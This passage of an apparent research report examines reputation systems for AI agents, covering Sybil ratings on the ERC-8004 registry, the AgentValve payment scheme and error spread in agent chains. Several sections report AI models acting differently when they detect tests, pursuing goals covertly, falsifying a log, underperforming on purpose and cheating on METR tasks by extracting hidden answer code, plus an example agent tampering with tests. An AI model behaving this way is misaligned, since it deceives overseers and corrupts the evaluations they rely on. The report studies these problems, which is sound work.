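To test the third condition, the researchers looked for a declared payment or a link to a task in the file attached to each rating. Almost no ratings had either. Attaching evidence is optional, so the interactions may still have happened. The researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made a payment of the type used by x402, a protocol for automatic payments between programs. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have used free services or paid another way, but nobody can tell those reviewers from people who never used the agent.

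For the fourth condition, the study compares the $0.0027 cost of an attack on Base with the $0.70 that the median paid agent had received, which is 259 times as much. This is only a rough guide, because an attacker's gain can differ from an agent's past income. The gain might be nothing if no client reads the scores, or thousands of dollars if one large client does. The study didn't examine whether manipulated ratings had cost anyone money.

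### Why tags did not create scoped scores

Ratings with the same tag use different scales, so the tags don't provide reliable scoped scores, even though an assessor can ask for the average under one tag only. The 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher. Some reviewers evidently gave stars out of five and others marks out of 100, so the average of 36.5 describes neither group. The standard presents "reachable" as a yes-or-no tag, yet some values are as high as 65. On Base, all 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" are zero, which could mean that every trade failed or that zero means something else.

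The vocabulary also differs between blockchains. Reviewers on Ethereum mostly rate trust, liveness and quality, those on BNB Smart Chain rate traits such as personality and knowledge, and those on Base rate risk.

Vendors have started to work around the problem. QuickNode (2026) documents an explorer for the registry that calculates scores only from values between 0 and 100 that have an approved tag. This keeps out revenue figures, but a range filter alone would count four stars out of five as 4 out of 100.

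The study recommends an official list that gives each tag a unit, a valid range and a direction (whether higher is better). This list would make ratings comparable, but it wouldn't create scopes, because tags such as "liveness" and "quality" describe aspects of a service, as REGRET's ratings did, rather than kinds of work.

### How reliable the Sybil flags are

To identify suspected Sybils, the researchers traced each reviewer's account to its first funder, the account that first sent it the blockchain's own currency, which it needs to pay fees. They then traced that funder's first funder and grouped reviewers that led back to the same account. They combined groups across the three blockchains and excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funders, since these often serve many unrelated users.

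A shared funder shows a financial link between reviewers but doesn't show that one party controls them. A currency exchange that pays its customers from an ordinary account could link thousands of people who have never met, as could a company that gives its users a little currency to get started. The study has no confirmed Sybils to test the method on and doesn't give a false-positive rate.

One of the study's results could be a sign of false positives. On Base, 770 ratings declared a payment, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without evidence. The researchers conclude that a declared payment means little because anyone can make one up. But 669 of these ratings included a code identifying the payment, and all but one of those codes matched a real transfer into the escrow account of a single marketplace. The published figures fit two explanations: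 the flagged reviewers made sham purchases, or the method flagged genuine customers whose accounts had the same original funder.

Other evidence supports the flags. In one group on BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain, and 73% of the group's ratings were exactly 70. On Base, 80 accounts each gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one of these accounts never made another transaction. The main method can miss a group like this because a smart contract funded the accounts. An attacker could also avoid it by withdrawing money for each account separately from different exchanges.

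The flagged ratings didn't always raise agents' scores. Among agents with other ratings left, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, but raised them by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Ethereum agents with a working file and a declared service lost more, 15.9 points, which is consistent with vendors inflating the scores of agents that clients are most likely to hire. Thousands of identical scores of 70 look more like automated submissions than a vendor's attempt to promote its product.

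The percentages are therefore best understood as the share of reviewers who may not be independent. That possibility is reason enough for an assessor to leave out these reviewers' ratings, since the Beta model counts every rating as a separate outcome.

### The case for storing raw ratings

The registry's specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, leaves scoring to separate services, along with auditing and insurance. CryptoSlate notes that the specification warns about Sybil attacks on unfiltered summaries, which is why anyone requesting an average has to supply a list of reviewers. On this view, the study criticises the registry for not doing a job that its specification leaves to others. Different assessors need different scores, and a registry that stores everything lets each of them calculate its own.

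The researchers accept that the flexibility is deliberate but say the suggested defences don't work yet. The services meant to rate the reviewers don't exist, filtering by tag fails because the tags have no fixed meaning, and outside scoring services have to start from the same unreliable ratings.

The required list of reviewers is the kind of starting point that Cheng and Friedman's theorem calls for, and it would work well for an assessor that already knew some honest reviewers. But most assessors consult a public registry because they don't know anyone who has used the agent. BNB Smart Chain has only 76 reviewers, 45 of them suspect, so an assessor there may find nobody suitable to list.

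An earlier draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent that accepted a task to authorise the client to rate it. The live registry dropped this requirement. The rule would have blocked false complaints from strangers, but it would not have prevented mutual praise, since a vendor would authorise its own fake clients.

### The registry since May 2026

The registry has grown quickly since the study ended. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered identities by October 2026, although that count may include more than the three blockchains in the study. There is no sign that the rules for ratings have changed. The specification still treats payments separately and proof of payment as an optional addition.

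Later research on the registry doesn't settle whether its ratings have become more honest. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David analysed Ethereum data up to 9 June and found that more active agents tended to have higher adjusted reputations, but cautions that the link isn't strictly causal. The link also doesn't rule out manipulation, because a vendor that fakes ratings can fake activity too.

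Each blockchain still keeps its own records. The proposal *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes an agent with a separate identity and reputation score on each of three blockchains, and no proof on any of them that the three identities belong to the same agent. This makes whitewashing easy, since an agent with a bad record on one blockchain can start afresh on another. The proposal would link such identities, but this helps against whitewashing only if owners can't leave out those with bad records.

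### Proofs, deposits, medians and random checkers

The most obvious remedy is to accept a rating only from someone who has paid the agent. The study recommends requiring each rating to refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task, or at least showing separate counts of ratings with and without evidence. The registry would have to verify the payment, which is difficult when several agents share one account or a marketplace holds the money in escrow. The researchers had the same problem and often couldn't tell which agent a payment was for.

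Verifying payments doesn't prevent sham transactions, because a vendor that buys from itself gets its money back. If a marketplace keeps 5% of each sale, 100 sham purchases at $1 each cost the vendor $5. That is far more than the 27 cents that 100 ratings cost on Base today, but still little for a record of 100 satisfied customers. Weighting ratings by the amount paid makes large frauds more expensive, but it also gives the richest customers the most influence.

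A deposit can make lying costly if the reviewer loses it when a rating is found to be false. Someone who puts down $10 for each of 20 false complaints has $200 at risk. But one contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum argued that, without a way to verify claims and settle disputes, deposits give most applications too little security. Deposits also discourage honest reviewers, who gain little from rating an agent and have to tie up money to do it.

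Replacing the mean with the median prevents an attacker from distorting the score with one enormous number, because an attacker needs about half of the ratings to control a median completely. That is good protection for an agent with 1,552 independent ratings, but the average agent in the registry has between two and seven. If an agent has ratings of 60, 70 and 80, three false ratings of 100, which together cost less than a cent on Base, raise the median from 70 to 90. The median also doesn't work for plain successes and failures, because an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 95% of the time both have a median result of "success".

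The study also recommends limiting the influence of each reviewer, after finding one on Base that had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A limit per account only makes the attacker open more accounts, so the researchers suggest a limit for each group of accounts with a common funder. That rule would give attackers a strong reason to use separate funders. It would also make the customers of one exchange share a single vote, because the exchange would count as their common funder.

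Another possibility is to have randomly chosen checkers examine the work, so that the vendor can't pick its own reviewers. Suppose three checkers decide by majority and an attacker controls a share q of a large pool. The chance that the attacker controls the majority is

3q² × (1 − q) + q³

An attacker who controls 10% of the pool decides 2.8% of cases, and one who controls half the pool decides half of them. Random selection therefore works only if something else keeps Sybils out of the pool, which is the problem Douceur described. It also triples the work of checking. ERC-8004's validation registry could record such checks, but the study found no working version of the registry on the three main networks.

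### AgentValve: limiting what Sybils can take

AgentValve, the system that Zhang, Luo and Kate published in October 2026, accepts that fake identities will exist and limits how much money they can obtain. It represents trust as a network of links, each with a capacity in money. If one agent trusts another up to $10, the link between them has a capacity of $10. A buyer can pay a seller it doesn't know only if a chain of links connects them with enough unused capacity, or if several chains have enough between them. Each payment goes through these steps:

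1. The buyer's software, or a separate service, finds suitable chains of links.
2. A smart contract checks them, pays the seller and reserves the amount of the payment on every link used, so that no other payment can use the same capacity.
3. The buyer reports how the job went. A positive report releases the reserved capacity and adds the amount of the payment to a direct link from buyer to seller. A neutral report only releases the capacity, as does silence past a deadline. A negative report destroys it.

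Zhang, Luo and Kate prove that, at any moment,

possible losses of honest agents ≤ total capacity of links from honest agents to the attacker's identities

Every chain from an honest buyer to a fake seller must cross from the honest part of the network to the attacker's part. The payment reserves its full amount at that crossing, and no other payment can use that capacity in the meantime. If two honest agents each trust an attacker with up to $10, honest agents can lose at most $20 in total. The attacker can create 10,000 more identities that trust each other with millions of dollars, but this adds no capacity at the crossing.

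Like the fix for EigenTrust, the guarantee depends on a trusted starting point, here a few initial accounts called TrustRoots that the proof assumes are honest. A new seller can buy its first capacity from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to that capacity, so splitting the money among a hundred fake sellers buys no more total capacity than giving it all to one.

False complaints can also destroy capacity that honest agents need. The system limits this damage by limiting the length of each chain. If chains have at most six links, an attacker that has paid honest sellers $100 can destroy at most $500 of capacity between honest agents. That limit counts gross payments, so an attacker that gets refunds could do the same damage for less money.

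In the tests, Zhang, Luo and Kate added up to 10,000 fake identities to a network derived from Ethereum payments between January and August 2026. The amount at risk stayed at the limit, but it grew 10,000-fold under two simple policies that allowed more spending as the number or value of positive ratings rose. The comparison illustrates the proof but doesn't test it independently, because the fake identities added no capacity from honest agents and the two policies had no defence against fake identities.

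The tests of practicality are more informative. The Ethereum network was small, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, and the system had to refuse many ordinary payments:

| Limits on the route | Payments accepted, Ethereum network | Payments accepted, large simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| 6 links per chain, 4 chains | 41% | 85% |
| 10 links per chain, 8 chains | 50% | 100% |

On the Ethereum network, 44% of requests had no route of any length with enough capacity. The simulated network had 8,192 agents, each with six outgoing links, and real markets may never be so well connected. The simplest payments, along a single direct link, cost $0.04 to $0.21 in fees, which is acceptable for a $50 job but too much for a task priced at a few cents.

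The guarantee covers possible losses at one moment, and an attacker can raise the limit over time. After ten good jobs at $10 each, the buyer's direct link to the seller has a capacity of $100, so the seller can take a $100 payment and deliver nothing. Zhang, Luo and Kate also acknowledge that a buyer may not notice the fraud before the deadline. In that case, the system releases the capacity as if nothing had gone wrong, so the seller can steal the same amount again.

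Ethereum's proposed standard *ERC-8107* also derives trust from chains of endorsements. It adds a way for an agent to refuse to deal with another, overriding any endorsements from others. This would help a buyer only after it has discovered a fraud.

AgentValve also doesn't separate capacity by kind of work. A seller that earned $100 of capacity by sorting tickets could use it to accept a $100 job issuing refunds. This is reputation laundering, although the capacity limits the loss.

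## When a good record does not predict good conduct

An agent's record can mislead an assessor even if every job was real and every rating honest. The vendor may be waiting for a job worth stealing from, or the agent may work differently when someone is checking. An update may also have replaced the software that earned the record but kept its name.

### Building up trust in order to betray it

Suppose a vendor earns 1 for each honest job and values each later job at 95% of the one before, because later money is worth less and the work might dry up. Staying honest from now on is worth

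1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20

If the vendor steals on the current job, the harshest punishment a reputation system can impose is for its customers to exclude it for good, so that it earns nothing afterwards. Even then, a single theft is profitable if it is worth more than 20 times the vendor's profit per job, or $80 at a profit of $4 per job.

The agent's past doesn't appear in this calculation. Honesty is worth 20 after ten good jobs or ten thousand, so a longer record doesn't make betrayal less tempting. It may well make betrayal easier, since owners hand larger sums to agents with long records. The limit also depends on how much the vendor cares about the future, which an assessor can't observe. If each later job is worth 99% of the one before, honesty is worth 100. If the figure is 80%, perhaps because the vendor is close to bankruptcy, honesty is worth only 5.

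Excluding a vendor for good is difficult when it can return under a new name. Suppose it must then complete k jobs without profit before customers treat it as established. Theft pays if it brings in more than

20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ⁺¹)

| What happens after the theft | Theft pays above |
|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion | 20 |
| New name, 50 jobs without profit | 18.5 |
| New name, 20 jobs without profit | 13.2 |
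| New name, 10 jobs without profit | 8.6 |
| New name, full profit at once | 1 |

The same limits apply to a vendor that plans to steal again under each new name. In the last row, any theft worth more than one honest job is profitable.

*Rational Trust Modeling* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two ways of calculating a seller's trust score. Under the first, cheating is always an equilibrium. The second gives sellers credit for years in the market and completed transactions, which a seller who cheats and later returns has to build up again. Honesty is then an equilibrium if the long-term loss from cheating exceeds the extra gain.

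### Sellers who cash in a good rating

Online markets have long had this problem. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes several tactics that Kerr and Cohen studied in 2006. A seller can behave honestly in small sales and cheat in a very large one, which researchers call value imbalance. It can also cheat many buyers before the first complaint affects its score, which is called reputation lag. Or it can cheat just before leaving the market, when it no longer needs a good reputation. Kerr and Cohen later found that combinations of these attacks defeated every trust model they investigated.

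*ReputationPro* reports that value imbalance has occurred in real markets, and attributes it to models that calculate one trust value from a seller's past sales and apply it to whatever the seller offers next. The office agent's refund record has the same weakness if all 23 refunds were small.

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found that eBay sellers received more negative feedback just before leaving than they had on average over their lifetime on the site. This pattern could have arisen because some sellers planned to cheat and leave, or because some fell ill or ran out of money, served their last customers badly and gave up.

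Other results from Cabral and Hortacsu suggest that punishment can make conduct worse. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%, and further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first. An earlier version of their paper includes a model in which a seller with a damaged reputation makes less effort. The calculation above gives one possible reason. If a bad rating halves the profit on every job, honesty is worth 10 instead of 20, and thefts between 10 and 20 become profitable. An assessor that lowers an agent's score should therefore consider lowering the agent's spending limit at the same time.

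A planned exit has the same effect. Honesty is worth only 4.5 when five jobs remain before a vendor withdraws its agent, and 1 on the last job.

### Caps on the value at risk

An owner can respond by keeping every possible theft below the limit. With permanent exclusion and a profit of $4 per job, that means never giving the agent access to more than $80 at a time. The cap has to cover the agent's open jobs combined, since a vendor could steal from all of them at once.

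The $80 figure also assumes that the owner notices a theft immediately. If the owner notices only after ten jobs, the vendor can take the capped amount ten times, and the safe cap falls from 20 to about 2.5 times the profit on a job, or $10. Random audits leave a similar gap. If the owner audits a share q of jobs and every audit catches any theft, a theft pays above

1 + 19 × q

An owner who audits one job in ten should therefore set the cap below 2.9 times the profit on a job, or $11.60.

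Trunits, an older reputation model, limits the value of a transaction. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) credits it with solving value imbalance and partly solving the problem of cheats who return under new names, but still lists sudden exit among its weaknesses. A vendor that is leaving has no future profit to lose, so a cap limits what it can take but doesn't remove the incentive to cheat. The same is true of an outside attacker who takes control of an honest vendor's agent. Caps also put honest vendors at a disadvantage, because they keep reliable agents away from large jobs.

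### Conduct that changes under assessment

An agent may behave better in a test than in ordinary work even if its vendor is honest. Suppose the office agent gets 98% of refunds right when it expects a review and 80% when it doesn't. Reviewing more refunds when the agent expects it would make the owner more confident in the 98% figure but wouldn't reveal the 80%.

Language models can often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to pursue goals covertly. Apollo Research reports on its *Scheming research* page that the training significantly reduced covert behaviour but did not eliminate it, and that the models' growing ability to recognise the tests complicated the results.

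In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya described part of the training of one of the models, o3. During a stage meant only to improve its capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The 2025 study had found that such reasoning influenced how often the model misbehaved.

Newer measurements confirm that models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to do this for 746 transcripts. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best. Writing style may account for some of this. In a separate comparison, all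 six models judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. The study measured only what models can do when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

It is less clear whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 48% of samples GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded, and in 14% it showed awareness of an alignment test. It took fewer covert actions in the samples where it mentioned such a test, but differences between the test environments explained that correlation. Apollo Research still couldn't rule out that the model behaved better in these tests than elsewhere.

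A more direct method is to suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness and see how its behaviour changes. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, notably cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic again reported what appeared to be only modest effects for the later Claude Opus 4.8. The evidence, much of it from the companies that sell the models, supports some doubt about records made in tests, but it doesn't show that models generally behave well in tests and badly outside them.

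Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found comments about tests in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This drop does not show whether the newer model thinks about tests less or only writes about them less. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 has significant awareness of tests and does not always put it into words.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the same problem with o3. When they tested whether it would falsify a log, the rate of reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between late capability training and release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They don't yet know whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing that reasoning down. In another test that gave the model a reason to underperform on purpose, both rates rose, with misconduct going from 1.7% to 10.8%.

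This problem seems to affect records from live work less than records from tests. In samples of real traffic, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. These figures include only reasoning the models wrote down.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

Even when an assessor has every run on file, the result can depend on how it counts rule-breaking. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three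 ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, so a horizon of 270 hours is far beyond what the test can measure. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It also believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different record. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this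 didn't change its conclusions.

The office agent's code record could have the same problem. Suppose a reviewer finds that 10 of its 45 successful changes passed only because the agent had tampered with the tests. The agent's mean is 0.88 if those changes count as successes, 0.86 if the owner discards them and 0.69 if they count as failures. The owner wants to know how likely the next change is to be acceptable, so 0.69 is the figure to use. Discarding the ten would be right only if the agent were going to stop tampering.

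Whether a test result is valid evidence doesn't depend on whether the agent understood the rule. NIST, the US standards institute, says of tests in general that if a model finds a solution the evaluator didn't intend, the test may not be measuring what the evaluator thinks, whatever the model's intent. Intent does matter for the separate record of integrity violations.

### The same name with a different agent behind it

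An agent's record can also become outdated when the agent changes. OpenAI says it continually updates its models, so results for a recent snapshot may differ slightly from those it published earlier under the same name. In August 2026, OpenAI issued an update to GPT-5.6 with new safety evaluations. It ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting and the capability tests at the highest. An agent's settings can therefore matter as well as its version, and a new prompt or tool can change its conduct even if the model stays the same.

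Suppose the vendor replaces the model behind the ticket agent, which has 480 successes in 500 attempts. The owner can keep the record, reset it or carry over part of it. Carrying over 20% leaves 96 successes and 4 failures, which gives Beta(97, 5). The last two columns of the table show the mean after 50 more tickets if the new version gets 48 or 40 right, respectively.

| Treatment of the old record | Mean at the change | 5% lower bound | Mean after 48 of 50 | Mean after 40 of 50 |
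|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Carry over 20% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Reset | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Carrying over 20% of the old record leaves the mean almost unchanged but makes the standard deviation about 2.4 times as large. This is sensible if updates usually make small differences, but it works less well if an update occasionally breaks the agent, because 100 old tickets still outweigh the first 50 new ones. A full reset reacts fastest to a bad update but discards useful evidence after a harmless one.

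The owner can also include the chance of a break in the calculation. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the update made the old record irrelevant, and that the owner would return to the uniform prior if it did. The lower bound immediately falls to 0.50. If the new version then gets its first ten tickets right, the chance that the old record is irrelevant drops to about 1.5%, and the lower bound returns to about 0.94. A short retest can therefore restore most of the old record's value. It would often miss a smaller decline, since an agent that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten tickets in a row right.

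Frequent updates keep the record short. If the office agent handles five refunds a week, its vendor updates it every four weeks, and 20% of the record carries over each time, the record never exceeds 25 refunds. Even with no mistakes, the agent's lower bound would peak at 0.89 just before each update and drop to 0.61 just after. An owner who needs a bound of 0.98 would have to keep the same version for longer or find evidence that the updates don't affect refunds.

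A vendor could also abuse resets by shipping a trivial update to erase a bad record, which has the same effect as whitewashing. The owner can prevent this by using the lower of the old and new scores until the new version has a reasonable record of its own.

If an agent changes owner but the same software keeps running, its record of competence probably still applies, but the previous owner's honesty is no evidence of the new owner's. Whoever buys an ERC-8004 identity also gets its ratings. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the registry clears the agent's payment address when the identity is transferred. It also logs each transfer publicly, so an assessor can see when a new owner took over. But a transfer alone is weak evidence of fraud. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities at registration and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses,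 which looks like ordinary distribution to users.

Dishonest buyers may be willing to pay more than honest ones for an identity with a good record. Under the earlier assumptions, an honest vendor would pay up to 8 for an identity that lets it skip ten jobs without profit. A vendor planning a single theft worth 30 would pay up to 12 to commit it now instead of ten jobs later. An assessor should therefore at least return an agent to the newcomer spending limit after a sale, even if the agent keeps its competence score.

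### Keeping the conditions similar

An agent's record supports predictions only for conditions like those in which the agent earned it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions about its own tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." One could object that an owner controls many of these conditions and can keep them fairly stable.

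The owner can limit stakes to the range the record covers, use a fixed version of the agent where the vendor allows it, and retest after each change. To keep scrutiny similar, the owner can pick jobs to audit at random after the agent has finished them, so the agent can't know which ones someone will check. For example, if an agent that handles refunds gets 20% of them wrong, 14 audits have a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. If it gets 5% wrong, the owner needs 59 audits for a 95% chance.

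Developers try to make tests resemble real use for the same reason. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the last reply. OpenAI acknowledges that traffic changes over time and that it can't fully recreate the original conditions. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li and colleagues tried a related method and found that models still rated conversations differently depending on which family of models had originally written them, even after the last nine messages had been replaced. An owner who audits live refunds avoids this problem, because the work is real.

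Monitoring helps most if it covers all of the agent's work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model that behaves well only because it expects monitoring may misbehave wherever it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is unmonitored. If the owner logs refunds but not discount codes, a clean refund record is weak evidence that the agent handles discount codes properly.

These measures work well for frequent, small jobs such as refunds. They help much less with a rare action that could do great harm, because the agent has no record with stakes that high. For such an action, the owner still needs backups and a person's approval, however good the agent's record is.

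## How errors of trust spread and grow

An owner who misjudges one agent can usually limit the damage by capping what that agent may do. Such mistakes do more harm when agents rely on each other, or when a score affects which evidence the assessor collects next. Experiments on language-model agents have measured how errors pass between agents and what happens when several agents receive the same wrong information. The claim that early luck decides which agents get work is based on arithmetic and older simulations, and the claim that people check trusted machines less carefully is based mostly on research on other kinds of automation.

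### Errors in a chain of agents

Suppose the office agent passes each refund through a chain of ten agents, one of which reads the message, another finds the order, and so on. If each agent gets its step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

To get 95% of refunds right, each of the ten agents would need a reliability of about 0.995. Scoring the chain by its lowest-scoring agent would hide how errors add up, because these ten agents would together score 0.95. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) combines several layers of trust with a formula that has this weakest-link rule as its limiting case.

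The multiplication assumes that no agent corrects an earlier mistake. If each agent also repairs 30% of the mistakes it inherits, the chance that the work is right after each step is

new chance = 0.95 × old chance + 0.3 × (1 − old chance)

After ten steps, this chance is 0.86 instead of 0.60.

Experiments have found different amounts of correction. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains built from three language models, in which each agent saw the question and all earlier answers. They split the answers into factual claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning weaker support from reference facts and a judging model. In chains of three agents, the average score improved from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents may have removed or softened doubtful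 claims without getting more of the facts right.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single false claim through groups of agents and saw far less correction. By the end, 82% to 100% of the agents had adopted the claim, depending on how they were linked. Their model of the spread uses the chance that an agent picks up the claim from one linked agent in a round and the chance that it later drops the claim. For groups without a central agent, the best-fitting values were 0.37 and 0.025. An agent linked to three others that hold the claim therefore has a 1 − 0.63³ = 0.75 chance of adopting it in the next round.

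These results are compatible because the average quality of claims can improve while a particular false claim survives. That false claim may matter more to an owner than the average quality does. For example, if the first agent gets the customer's account number wrong, nine well-written steps afterwards don't help.

One remedy is to track where each claim came from. Xie and colleagues added software that traces claims through the messages and intervenes when needed, which stopped the false claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures whether each agent passes on a claim's source, evidence and support status unchanged. The measure covers one stage at a time, so even a high value can mean large losses over many stages. If each agent independently preserved this information 95% of the time, it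 would survive ten stages in only about 60% of cases.

### Trusting the agents that an agent chooses

The owner may not know which agents are doing the work, because the office agent might hire a payment agent, which then hires a fraud checker. A good refund record is evidence that the office agent handles refunds well, but choosing subcontractors and checking their work are different scopes.

Tomašev and colleagues consider a chain in which agent A hires B and B hires C. A usually can't watch C, so it has to judge how well B monitors C from reports that B signs. Suppose C gets 90% of its work right. If B finds and fixes 80% of C's mistakes, 98% of the work that reaches A is right. If B signs the reports without checking the work, only 90% is right, but the signature looks the same.

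An assessor can estimate C's reliability from such reports by repeating the discounting step that Jøsang and Ismail used for witnesses. Suppose an agent has seen C complete 18 tasks without a mistake, which gives a belief of 18/20 = 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If each recipient trusts the sender's reports at 0.9, the belief loses a tenth of its value every time an agent passes it on:

| Agents between the assessor and the original opinion | Belief | Equivalent successes | Mean | 5% lower bound |
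|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 8.5 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 5.4 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 2.3 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

(When no agents are in between, we treat the assessor as holding the original opinion.) As the chain gets longer, the mean moves towards 0.5 because the assessor knows less about C. The chance that a job passing through all these agents will succeed is a different quantity, which moves towards zero.

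Discounting works badly when the assessor bases its trust in an agent's reports on the agent's record of doing work. The spies in the EigenTrust simulations exploited this weakness. Discounting also treats an unreliable report as merely uninformative, so praise from a known liar still raises a stranger's score slightly, even if the liar only praises its partners.

Reports can also share an origin. If the same opinion reaches the owner through two separate routes, each with two agents in between, adding the reports doubles the evidence from 5.4 equivalent successes to 10.8. The mean rises from 0.86 to 0.92, although nobody has observed anything new. The owner can avoid this double counting only by knowing who made the original observation.

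Tomašev and colleagues propose two limits on delegation but do not test either. Long chains would have stopping points where an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person who set the task for new authority. They also suggest that an agent that is good at its own work but poor at judging others should need an outside verifier's approval before it delegates.

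### When agents report their own quality

An agent looking for a subcontractor may have nothing to go on but the candidates' own claims. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated a choice among ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Three of them overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45, while the rest were honest. He then ran a small test with real Claude models:

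| How the program chose an agent | Quality in simulation, out of 1 | Score with real models, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| Highest self-claimed quality | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 | 9.30 |

The simulated result follows from the setup, because the three exaggerators made the highest claims and therefore got every task. In the last row, the program knew each agent's true quality, so 0.95 is a ceiling rather than what a real verification service would achieve. Prakash also varied the number of agents, the share that exaggerated and the size of the exaggeration. Choosing agents by their own claims did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 settings, mostly when at least 30% of agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. With fewer or milder exaggerators, using the claims could still be better than choosing at random.

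The test with real models is weak evidence. It used ten tasks and three agents, one of which could write only one or two sentences but claimed the highest quality. Claude Sonnet judged the answers, including its own. Choosing agents by verified quality did no better than choosing at random.

Prakash's remedy is to label each quality figure as the agent's own claim, an observation by the software that runs the agent, a third party's attestation or an outside benchmark result. A program can then ignore self-claims. This seems sensible, but it only helps if someone issues reliable attestations, and Prakash leaves the system for issuing them to later work.

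### Finding the agent at fault

When a chain of agents fails, an assessor can make matters worse by lowering the wrong agent's score. If one agent misreads an order number, the payment agent may make the visible mistake by refunding the wrong order.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, deal with this by comparing a faulty run with a reference run. They measure how much each agent's work got worse and subtract what its inputs explain:

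own fault = decline in the agent's work − decline explained by its inputs

Suppose the payment agent's work declines by 0.6, with 0.5 of that due to faulty inputs, while the reader's work declines by 0.4 even though its inputs are sound. The reader is then at fault for 0.4 and the payment agent for 0.1, although the payment agent's work declined more.

To test the method, Yu and colleagues deliberately disabled one agent. The method identified that agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for blaming the agent with the largest decline, and false positives fell from 23% to 5%. In a separate test, restoring the instructions of the agent the method identified raised the accuracy of the final answers from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%.

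An agent whose function is switched off may be easier to find than one that makes an occasional mistake, and an owner won't always have a reference run. A method that misses the faulty agent in nearly a quarter of cases can help a person decide where to look first, but it isn't accurate enough to use for lowering scores automatically.

### How early luck decides who gets work

Scores also affect which agents get the chance to improve them. Suppose the office agent and a rival both get 90% of refunds right. The owner tries each agent once. The office agent succeeds and the rival fails, so their Beta means are now 0.67 and 0.33.

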